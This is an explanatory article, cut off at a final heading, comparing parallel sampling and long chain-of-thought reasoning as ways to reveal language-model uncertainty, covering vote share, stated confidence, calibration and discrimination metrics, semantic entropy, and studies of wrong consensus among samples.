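# Sampling many answers versus reasoning longer: which better shows when a language model is unsure

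## What are the two approaches, and how is a model's doubt measured?

A large language model is a program that predicts what text comes next from the text so far. It answers a question by repeating that prediction until the answer is complete. Some answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so people who depend on language models want some sign of how unsure the model is about its answer.

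Two ways of using extra computation on a question can help show when a language model is unsure. In *parallel sampling*, someone asks the model the same question several times independently, with randomness in its word choice, and compares the answers. In *long reasoning*, the model writes an extended chain of thought in a single run before it answers. Developers adopted both methods because they raise accuracy. Researchers later used them to measure doubt, but in ways that do not always measure the same thing.

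### Parallel sampling

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the *temperature*, a number set by whoever runs the model. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first token would have a probability of 0.73 at $T = 1$, 0.88 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.62 at $T = 2$. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest logit, so repeated runs produce the same text. At higher temperatures, the model draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so two runs can diverge at an early word and end with different answers.

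Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, built a method on this. They first showed the model a few worked examples, so that it would write out its intermediate steps (its *chain of thought*) before answering. Then they drew 40 complete outputs, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, extracted the final answer $a_i$ from each, and returned the most common one:

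$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts votes. In one example question, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops twice, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When the model chose the top-scoring token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60, left out the second stop and answered 40. Two sampled outputs reached the correct answer of 25 by different routes: one subtracted both distances from 60, and the other first calculated that the second stop was at mile 45. The method rests on the hope that correct lines of reasoning will tend to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B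 model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The runs must not influence one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual temperature range and notes that the chains can all run at once because they do not interact. Forty samples therefore take about forty times the computation of one, but not necessarily forty times as long. The runs must also differ. When Wang and colleagues replaced random sampling with beam search, a procedure that keeps only the likeliest continuations, voting helped less because the paths were too similar. Finally, a program must be able to check whether two answers match. This is easy for numbers and lettered options, but free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, as is done when calculating a measure called semantic entropy.

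### Long reasoning

The chains of thought of 2022 were mostly a few sentences long. OpenAI's o1, announced on September 12, 2024, introduced much longer ones. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The company reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the time it spent on a problem. Researchers call the text such a model writes before its final answer a *reasoning trace*. According to OpenAI, the trace in current models can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, which the customer pays for but cannot read.

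The common label "reasoning budget" covers several different ways to set the amount of reasoning. The mildest is an effort setting. OpenAI's levels range from "none" to "max", though the available levels depend on the model. Within a level, the model still uses fewer tokens on simple tasks. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels for most recent Claude models and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate parameter caps the total output, and a run that hits the cap stops, possibly before producing an answer.

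Claude models of 2025 also accepted a token budget for reasoning. An example request from Anthropic allots 10,000 of a maximum 16,000 tokens to reasoning. Anthropic has since dropped that control from its leading models. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that either sets a fixed reasoning budget or turns reasoning off returns an error.

Researchers with direct access to a model can control the length of its reasoning more directly. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 reasoning traces, then controlled how long it reasoned. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends it, so the model had to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen it, they suppressed that marker whenever the model was about to produce it and appended the word "Wait". In one example, the model was asked how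 many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It spelled out the word, counted two and was about to stop. After "Wait" was added, it reread the question, counted again and got three.

This forced lengthening raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The gain flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and suppressing the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the s1 model improved at the fourth "Wait" and got worse at the fifth. Most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from comparing it with runs that the researchers had cut short, which lowered the model's score. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), the researchers inserted "Wait" until each trace reached an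 exact length, from 256 up to 16,384 tokens.

These differences matter when studying doubt. A model cut off halfway through a calculation has good reason to be unsure, but that reason doesn't apply to one that stops by itself. Adding "Wait" after a model has finished makes it reason longer, but also hints that something was wrong with its first answer, so a drop in confidence could come from the extra reasoning or from the hint. Comparing long traces with short ones at a single effort setting mixes the effect of length with that of difficulty, because the model tends to write longer traces on harder questions.

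### Using both at once

The two approaches can be combined. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with one sample each and 83% with a vote among 64 samples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77.3% with one sample, and the same voting method added less than one point. So sampling can still help a model that reasons at length, though the gain varies widely with the material.

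Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that reasoning longer is more effective than sampling many answers, because a vote among up to 64 samples from their starting model was still less accurate than s1. But s1 had extra training on reasoning traces, so the comparison changes the model as well as the method. It also measures accuracy, which may be a poor guide to how well either approach reveals doubt.

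There is reason to expect the two approaches to interfere with each other. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, note that a model may already consider several candidate answers within one long trace and discard all but one. In a model without such reasoning, those candidates would have appeared as disagreement between samples. Long reasoning could therefore resolve the model's doubt, or it could only move that doubt from the answers, where anyone can count disagreements, into the trace, which outsiders often cannot see. Sampling a reasoning model also takes a lot of computation, because each additional sample requires another complete trace.

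### Three kinds of signal

Agreement among answers is the simplest signal to compute. If $K$ runs produce the answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and $\hat{a}$ is the most common, the *vote share* is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

Wang and colleagues noticed in 2022 that the fraction of runs that agree rose and fell with accuracy, and they suggested low agreement as a sign that the model does not know the answer. This measure is coarse when there are few samples. With five runs it can only change in steps of 0.2, and with one run it is always 1, so it provides no information.

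*Stated confidence* is the probability a model gives, when asked, that its answer is right. It can be obtained from a single run. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests several prompts for this. The simplest asks for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. Others ask for a confidence at each step of the solution, or for the model's best few guesses with a confidence for each. The model generates the number as text, just as it generates the answer, and nothing forces that number to match any probability inside the model.

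The two signals can also be combined. Del and colleagues average the stated confidences of the runs that gave the majority answer. Suppose five runs on the question about Henry's stops gave 25, 25, 40, 25 and 25, with stated confidences of 90, 80, 95, 85 and 85 percent. The vote share is 0.8 and the averaged confidence is 0.85. The run that answered 40 stated the highest confidence, but the average excludes it, so it affects only the vote share.

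The third kind of signal consists of the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens, chiefly the *answer probability*, computed from the logits of the final answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did the early work on this signal in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that their largest models gave to the letters closely matched the frequency of right answers. For open questions, the model first proposed an answer, then was shown the question and the proposal again and asked whether the proposal was true. The researchers measured the probability it gave to "True". This worked better when the model was first shown a number of its own sampled answers, an early use of parallel sampling to inform a single judgement.

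How well probability measures doubt depends heavily on which tokens it covers. Wang and colleagues measured the length-adjusted probability of an entire output, including the reasoning steps and the answer. Right and wrong outputs were about equally likely, and weighting the votes by these probabilities gave 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain count. The two 2022 findings are compatible because the probability of a whole output depends on the wording of every sentence, and most of that wording has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

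The signals require different levels of access to the model. Vote share and stated confidence need only the text the model returns, while answer probability needs the logits or the token probabilities computed from them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has these, but they were already generally unavailable for closed reasoning models when Mei and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* now requires developers to remove both the temperature setting and the settings that return token probabilities from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra cannot run without reasoning. Anthropic also tells developers to leave out the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2. Customers can still send these models the same question twenty times, but the company decides how random the answers are. Since temperature affects how much the samples differ, a vote share of 0.8 from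 one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whatever its source, a confidence score can be good in two separate senses. It is *calibrated* if the numbers mean what they appear to mean, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In symbols, with $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer and $Y$ for the correct one,

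$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

It has good *discrimination* if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, whatever the scale.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The researcher sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

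$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but the quantity is easier to grasp as a contest between pairs. Pair every right answer with every wrong one, and count the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with half a point for a tie. If $c_i$ runs over the confidences of the $n_+$ right answers and $c_j$ over those of the $n_-$ wrong ones,

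$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers multiply by 100.

The *Brier score* mixes the two qualities. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

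Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.25)/5 = 0.19. Average confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.60, so with all five answers in one bin the ECE is 0.10.

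If every confidence is halved, to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 for the right answers and 0.35 and 0.25 for the wrong ones, the order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 5/6. But average confidence falls to 0.35, the one-bin ECE rises to 0.25, and the Brier score worsens to about 0.27. The model has gone from somewhat overconfident to badly underconfident, though its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

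Conversely, a model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which answers to check. If a model is right on 60% of questions and gives 60% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because a constant confidence can't rank right answers above wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, which is worse than the 0.19 in the example.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Someone with a set of graded answers can learn that a model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.45, and convert its scores accordingly. But no conversion that preserves the order of the scores will improve a poor ranking. That is a reason to care more about discrimination. Del and colleagues report AUROC alone, on the grounds that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and vote share comes in coarse steps, while Mei and colleagues measure mainly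 ECE. Del and colleagues describe stated confidence as a strong signal in reasoning models, whereas Mei and colleagues find these models typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% for wrong answers. Both can be true of the same model. If it states 97% when it is right and 88% when it is wrong, its scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the numbers themselves are misleading.

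Even two ECE figures may not be comparable, because ECE depends on how the answers are binned. In the example, ten equal-width bins would put each of the five answers in its own bin and raise the ECE from 0.10 to 0.38 with no change in the model. Mei and colleagues use equal-width bins, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. High accuracy can also mislead, since a model that always states near-certainty looks well calibrated on any test it almost always passes. AUROC has no bins, but it is noisy on small tests. Del and colleagues report an AUROC of 78.7 ± 1.0 for the stated confidence of a single run on 1,351 mathematics questions, and 66.4 ± 7.6 on 60 AIME problems, so a difference of five points on AIME alone means very little.

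Confidence scores are often used to decide on *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", or a system around it withholds the answer. The simplest rule is to abstain when confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the model in the example would give two answers, both right, and hold back three, one of which was also right. Choosing a threshold means deciding how much error (risk) to accept in exchange for more answers (coverage). The example also shows why calibration matters. After the scores are halved, the same threshold would suppress every answer, although the ranking is as good as before. A halved score would also mislead a user who reads "45%" and has no graded answers to compare it with.

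### Honesty about doubt

An overseer would like to know whether a model is honest about its doubt, as well as whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues wrote that honest AI systems must "accurately and faithfully evaluate their level of confidence" in their knowledge and reasoning. They used "honesty" broadly, to also cover truthfulness, self-knowledge and the absence of deception. For questions about confidence, a narrower sense is more useful, in which a model is honest about its doubt if it reports the doubt it has.

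Calibration tests a model's honesty about its doubt only indirectly. It compares the model's stated confidence with how often its answers are right, whereas honesty depends on whether that confidence matches the model's own uncertainty. A model that absorbed a popular error in training might give the same wrong answer in every sample, assign that answer a probability of 0.98 and state 95% confidence. Its calibration on such questions is terrible, but its stated confidence reflects its lack of doubt. A model that has learned to say "70%" after every answer is calibrated on a test where it happens to be right 70% of the time, even though its statements carry no information about its uncertainty on any particular question.

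Good discrimination does not prove self-knowledge either, because a model could rank its answers well just by recognising which questions are hard for anybody. Kadavath and colleagues saw this problem when they trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. To check, they took two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other model's, which suggests a little self-knowledge in addition to a sense of difficulty.

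Judging whether a model reports its doubt honestly requires comparing signals from that same model. If repeated sampling produces six different answers, each given with 95% confidence, the samples reveal uncertainty that the stated confidence leaves out. The model's written reasoning sometimes reveals it too. In an example from Mei and colleagues, a model was asked what year the painter Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It reasoned from when Serra was born and when his career began, and chose 1961 as the "most plausible" year, with 75% confidence. The correct year is 1969. When asked in a second pass to find flaws in that reasoning, the model said it rested on inexact biographical guesses and put its confidence at 20%. The lower number may reflect doubt that was present from the start, but because the second prompt asked for flaws, it might have produced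 a low number for a correct answer too.

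## Does agreement among samples show that an answer is right?

A model that gives the same answer in ten samples out of ten will very probably give it again in the eleventh. Agreement measures this consistency. It is evidence that the answer is right only if the model's wrong answers tend to vary, because an error would then usually have produced disagreement. Counting votes works well on the many questions where wrong answers do vary. But on other questions the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time, which researchers call *wrong consensus*, and taking more samples from the same model does not reveal the error.

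### From samples to a number

Suppose ten samples contain three different answers, with six votes for the first, three for the second and one for the third. The vote share is 0.6. It estimates a quantity that nobody can observe directly: the probability that this model gives the leading answer to this prompt at this temperature. The *standard error*, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is

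$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{K}}$$

where $v$ is the vote share and $K$ the number of samples. Here it comes to $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 10}$, or about 0.15, so the true probability could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9. Forty samples would halve the standard error, and it would take 160 to halve it again.

The standard error formula fails when all the samples agree. Ten identical answers give a standard error of zero, but a model that gives an answer 74% of the time will produce it ten times in a row about once in twenty attempts. In small samples, the winning answer's vote share also tends to overstate how often the model gives that answer, because the winner is picked after the votes are counted. If a model gave each of two answers half the time, the leading answer after ten samples would have 62% of the votes on average.

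Vote share ignores how the losing votes fall. A split of six and four and a split of six, one, one, one and one both give 0.6, though the second suggests a model with much less idea of the alternatives. *Entropy* takes in the whole spread:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of samples that gave answer $c$, and the natural logarithm makes the unit the *nat*. For the split of six, three and one,

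$$H = 0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.3 \times 1.204 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.90 \text{ nats.}$$

The six-four split has an entropy of 0.67, and the split with four stray answers has an entropy of 1.23. Entropy is zero when all ten samples agree and reaches its maximum, 2.30, when all ten differ.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Entropy computed on raw text counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. If the six matching answers in the example were each worded differently, the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.97, even though they would still mean the same thing. To deal with this, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed *semantic entropy* in 2023, which groups the answers by meaning and then applies the same formula to the groups.

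The grouping relies on a second, smaller model trained to classify whether one statement follows from another. It compares each pair of answers in both directions and counts them as equivalent only if each follows from the other. "March 1969" implies "1969", but "1969" does not imply "March 1969", so they go into separate groups. Separating equivalent answers by mistake makes the model that produced them look less sure than it is, while merging different answers hides real disagreement.

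Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues popularized semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect made-up answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared it with other detectors on four open models and two sets of factual questions. When they counted only errors on which the model's answers varied, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, the best of any method that needed no training. But this result leaves out errors that the model repeats across samples, which are the hardest for semantic entropy to detect because the answers agree.

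### Why more votes can make things worse

Take a question with two possible answers, where each sample has a 40% chance of being right. With an odd number $n$ of independent samples, the right answer wins the vote with probability

$$P(\text{right wins}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{\,n-k}$$

If a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of samples and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, taking more samples makes the majority vote less accurate. A vote of 9 is right about 27% of the time, a vote of 25 about 15%, and a vote of 101 about 2%. As the number of samples grows, the wrong answer's share of the vote settles at 0.6. The right answer's share settles at the same value on a question where each sample has a 60% chance of being right, so someone who sees only the votes can't tell the two questions apart.

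When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can pick the right one even if only 40% of samples give it. If the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong answers, each gets 10%, and drawing more samples makes the right answer nearly certain to win. The right answer only needs to be more common than the most common wrong answer, so the value of a vote depends on how often the wrong samples agree with each other.

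*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested majority voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because on a few questions the chance of a right answer rose by as much as 66 or 70 percentage points.

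That headline count overstates the harm because it includes any drop at all. A question counts as harmed even if accuracy only falls from 3% with a single sample to zero with a vote. The results for the questions with the highest agreement are more worrying for anyone hoping to use agreement as a warning. In that group, Qwen's leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, which is barely above the 25% expected from guessing and lower than in its low-agreement group.

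Bahuguna also used agreement to decide when to stop sampling. The system drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise took a vote of 64. Compared with always using 64 samples, this needed 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, and accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points. Agreement therefore saved computation but did not identify the questions on which voting did harm. The models were weak and the material very hard, so the size of the effect should not carry over to stronger models.

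The effect persists in a more capable model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. The 48% figure is rough because students on a graduate course collected the data in separate runs and did not log the model version.

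### Do samples behave like independent votes?

The binomial arithmetic assumes that the model has a fixed preference among the answers to each question and draws each sample independently from it. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on votes in which a wrong answer won.

They worked with several runs per question, where each run was a batch of samples with its own vote. For a given run, they used the question's other runs to estimate how often the model chose each answer. Then they simulated votes by drawing independently with those probabilities, kept the simulated runs in which a wrong answer won, and compared the agreement in them with the agreement in the real ones:

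$$\phi = \frac{\text{average vote share in simulated wrong runs}}{\text{average vote share in real wrong runs}}$$

A value of 1 means a fixed preference plus independent draws accounts for all the agreement. A value of 0.7 means the real samples agreed more than independent draws would.

In five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 32 votes per run, $\phi$ was close to 1 on both GPQA Diamond and the high-school competition problems of AIME, so the simple arithmetic describes these models well. More samples only measure the model's preference more precisely, even when it prefers a wrong answer.

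The results were different for GPT-4.1, for which Zhang and colleagues reused Ding's data. Its $\phi$ was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA Diamond but only 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. Low accuracy alone does not explain the low AIME values, because the open model Qwen3.5-122B had an AIME accuracy of 22%, within GPT-4.1's range, and its $\phi$ was still near 1. GPT-4.1's preference may have shifted from run to run, and a simulation that allowed such shifts more than accounted for the leftover agreement. Shifts would also fit how the data were collected, since the files do not record the temperature. But the open models all ran under one fixed protocol and GPT-4.1 did not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the collection method.

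If samples within a batch depend on one another, fifty of them provide less information than fifty independent ones, so the usual formula underestimates the standard error.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan and colleagues took the model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, and *inconsistent* otherwise.

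The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent errors. Much of this drop follows from the definition of these errors, so it shouldn't be read as a discovery about semantic entropy. If all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can have a lower one. The best score to expect is therefore about 0.5, a tie, and right answers whose samples vary lower it further.

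In the same experiments, which covered nine Qwen and Llama models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so the overall AUROC on a test is roughly a weighted average of the AUROCs for self-consistent and inconsistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of school science questions, Tan and colleagues report 0.46 for self-consistent errors and 0.88 for inconsistent ones. If a quarter of the errors were self-consistent, the overall AUROC would be about 0.78. If half were, it would be 0.67. If that share grows as models improve, the overall AUROC could keep falling even though agreement detects inconsistent errors as well as before.

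Methods that don't use sampling also struggled. Kadavath and colleagues' technique of asking the model whether its own answer is true had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent ones. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations did better on self-consistent errors, with 0.75 to 0.86, but it also did worse on them than on inconsistent ones. A wrong consensus is evidently hard to tell from knowledge even with access to the model's internals. A second model is less likely to share the mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

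In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) selected wrong trivia answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, then asked each question ten more times at a temperature of 0.7. They found that 68.4% of these confident errors persisted in Mistral-7B and 72.3% in Qwen3-8B. At most about 7% of the new samples gave the right answer.

This persistence is not very surprising, because the researchers chose errors with high probability, which tend to repeat. An answer of four tokens with an average probability of 0.95 comes back word for word in about 81% of samples at a temperature of 1, and more often at lower temperatures. The researchers also used only answers above the 0.95 threshold, right and wrong alike, when they tested whether agreement among ten samples separates right from wrong answers. It did so with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. This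 result shows that agreement adds little once the probability is already very high. But the test left out less probable answers, where samples would vary more, so it doesn't show that agreement is useless on trivia questions in general.

Raising the temperature does not help much. At a temperature of 1.0, the persistence of Mistral's confident errors fell to 44.1%, but the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.548, which implies that the right answers had also become less stable. Voting over ten samples removed 6.8% of Llama-3-8B's confident errors while keeping 97.4% of its right answers.

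Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models, which have learned only to predict text, to 0.51 in versions trained to follow instructions. If this is right, such training is a major reason that samples agree on wrong answers. Their numbers need some caution, however, because one table lists 1,366 confident errors for the instruction-trained Mistral-7B and another lists 1,630 on the same number of questions.

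### What long reasoning does to wrong answers

None of these experiments isolates the effect of long reasoning. Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in training data, size and other ways, so a difference in agreement between the two may not come from the reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open-weight models whose reasoning trace can be turned on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes. For a broader comparison, Althoubi added two reasoning models, Olmo-3-Think 7B and 32B, and two models without reasoning training, Gemma-3 12B and 27B.

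Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 problems eight times, for 74,944 answers in all. The temperature was 0.6, and each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long. The problems came from three sets of mathematics questions with open answers (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two sets of multiple-choice questions (GPQA Diamond, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with ten). A program graded the answers by exact match.

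The central measure is the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one problem are the same. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, then

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose five of the eight samples are wrong. If four of them give 40 and one gives 35, the index is $(4 \times 3)/(5 \times 4) = 0.6$, and 40 beats the right answer by four votes to three. If two give 40 and the other three each give a different answer, the index is 0.1, and the right answer wins by three votes to two.

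Averaged over the problems with at least two wrong samples, the index rose in all ten comparisons when reasoning was on:

| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

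If the switch made no difference and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten would show a rise by chance once in 1,024 times. They are not independent, because they involve two models from one family answering the same problems. Most are also imprecise on their own, and four of the ten confidence intervals include zero. Althoubi therefore makes the more modest claim that two pairs of models each showed a rise on all five sets.

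Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, which might explain the rise in the index. Qwen3-8B got 19% of AIME answers right without reasoning and 72% with it, so its remaining errors come from harder problems, and hard problems might lead to a common wrong answer in either mode. To check this, Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes produced at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left, and a tenth had too few. The median rise was 0.12, close to the 0.13 without this restriction. This is the best evidence in the paper, although six of the nine intervals include zero and some comparisons use as few as 12 problems.

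The paper also reports that, on MATH-500, the 8B model produced 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it. Some drop would occur even if reasoning did not concentrate the errors, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer wrong answers to count. The multiple-choice results avoid this problem, since both modes used every available option and the errors were still more concentrated with reasoning on.

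The wider set of models followed the same pattern on MATH-500. The four reasoning configurations had a collision index of at least 0.48, and the other four had at most 0.44. The threshold of 0.45 that Althoubi had written down in advance therefore separated the two groups. The groups overlapped a little on the multiple-choice sets.

This fits Del and colleagues' suspicion that long reasoning makes doubt show up in the trace instead of in disagreement among the answers. The weights were identical in each pair, so writing the trace must be the immediate cause, although training may well have taught the model to settle on an answer this way. The effect seems to depend on letting the model stop by itself. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied again and lowered its accuracy.

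### Does the concentration ruin voting?

On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about 25% of the errors made with one sample, both in the reasoning configurations and in the others. It added only 1.1 percentage points to the accuracy of the reasoning configurations, compared with 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models were already 95% to 96% accurate on one sample and had little left to gain.

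In the paired Qwen3 comparisons, reasoning makes the errors on a given problem more alike, which hurts the vote. But it also reduces the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples are right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. When most samples are right, the right answer wins no matter how similar the wrong ones are.

The harm to voting should appear on problems where only a minority of samples are right, because the right answer can win there only if the wrong answers differ from one another. Across all eight configurations, the vote picked the right answer on 9.8% of such problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for the other models. Reasoning models did worse, as expected, but the difference is not statistically reliable, and Althoubi claims only that it is consistent with the main result.

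Althoubi tested whether giving some votes more weight, such as those with a higher answer probability or a shorter trace, improves on a plain count. Across 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight configurations and five problem sets, no improvement was significant after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five reached the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

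Weighting could hardly change overall accuracy because the weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. In the remaining 1,010 or so decisions, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, which may reflect a small benefit. If all eight samples give the same wrong answer, no weighting can produce the right one. The study tested only weighting with eight samples, so it does not rule out methods that discard doubtful samples before the vote or start with more samples.

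Long reasoning somewhat weakens agreement as a warning of error, but agreement still works fairly well, at least in open models of 8B to 32B parameters. For the 8B model, agreement's AUROC fell with reasoning from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four sets together. For the 32B model, it fell from 0.96 to 0.94 on MATH-500 and from 0.89 to 0.83 on the others. Turning reasoning off improved the AUROC on only three of the five sets. Entropy computed over the eight answers averaged between 0.83 and 0.88 in every configuration.

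Multiple-choice tests make agreement look worse than it is, because a model sometimes guesses right. Suppose a model has accuracy $a$ on questions where guessing succeeds with probability $c$, and suppose it either knows an answer or guesses at random. The share it knows is $s = (a-c)/(1-c)$. No signal taken from the model's own output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even an ideal signal has a maximum AUROC of

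$$\frac{s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 38.6% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. By this formula, it got only 18% of the questions right without guessing, more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses, and the ceiling was 0.735. The observed AUROC for agreement was 0.605, which is poor, but less poor against this ceiling than against a maximum of 1. The ceiling does not, however, explain the losses under long reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, reasoning raised Qwen3's ceiling, because the model guessed less often, but the AUROC for agreement hardly changed.

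### What repetition catches in strong models

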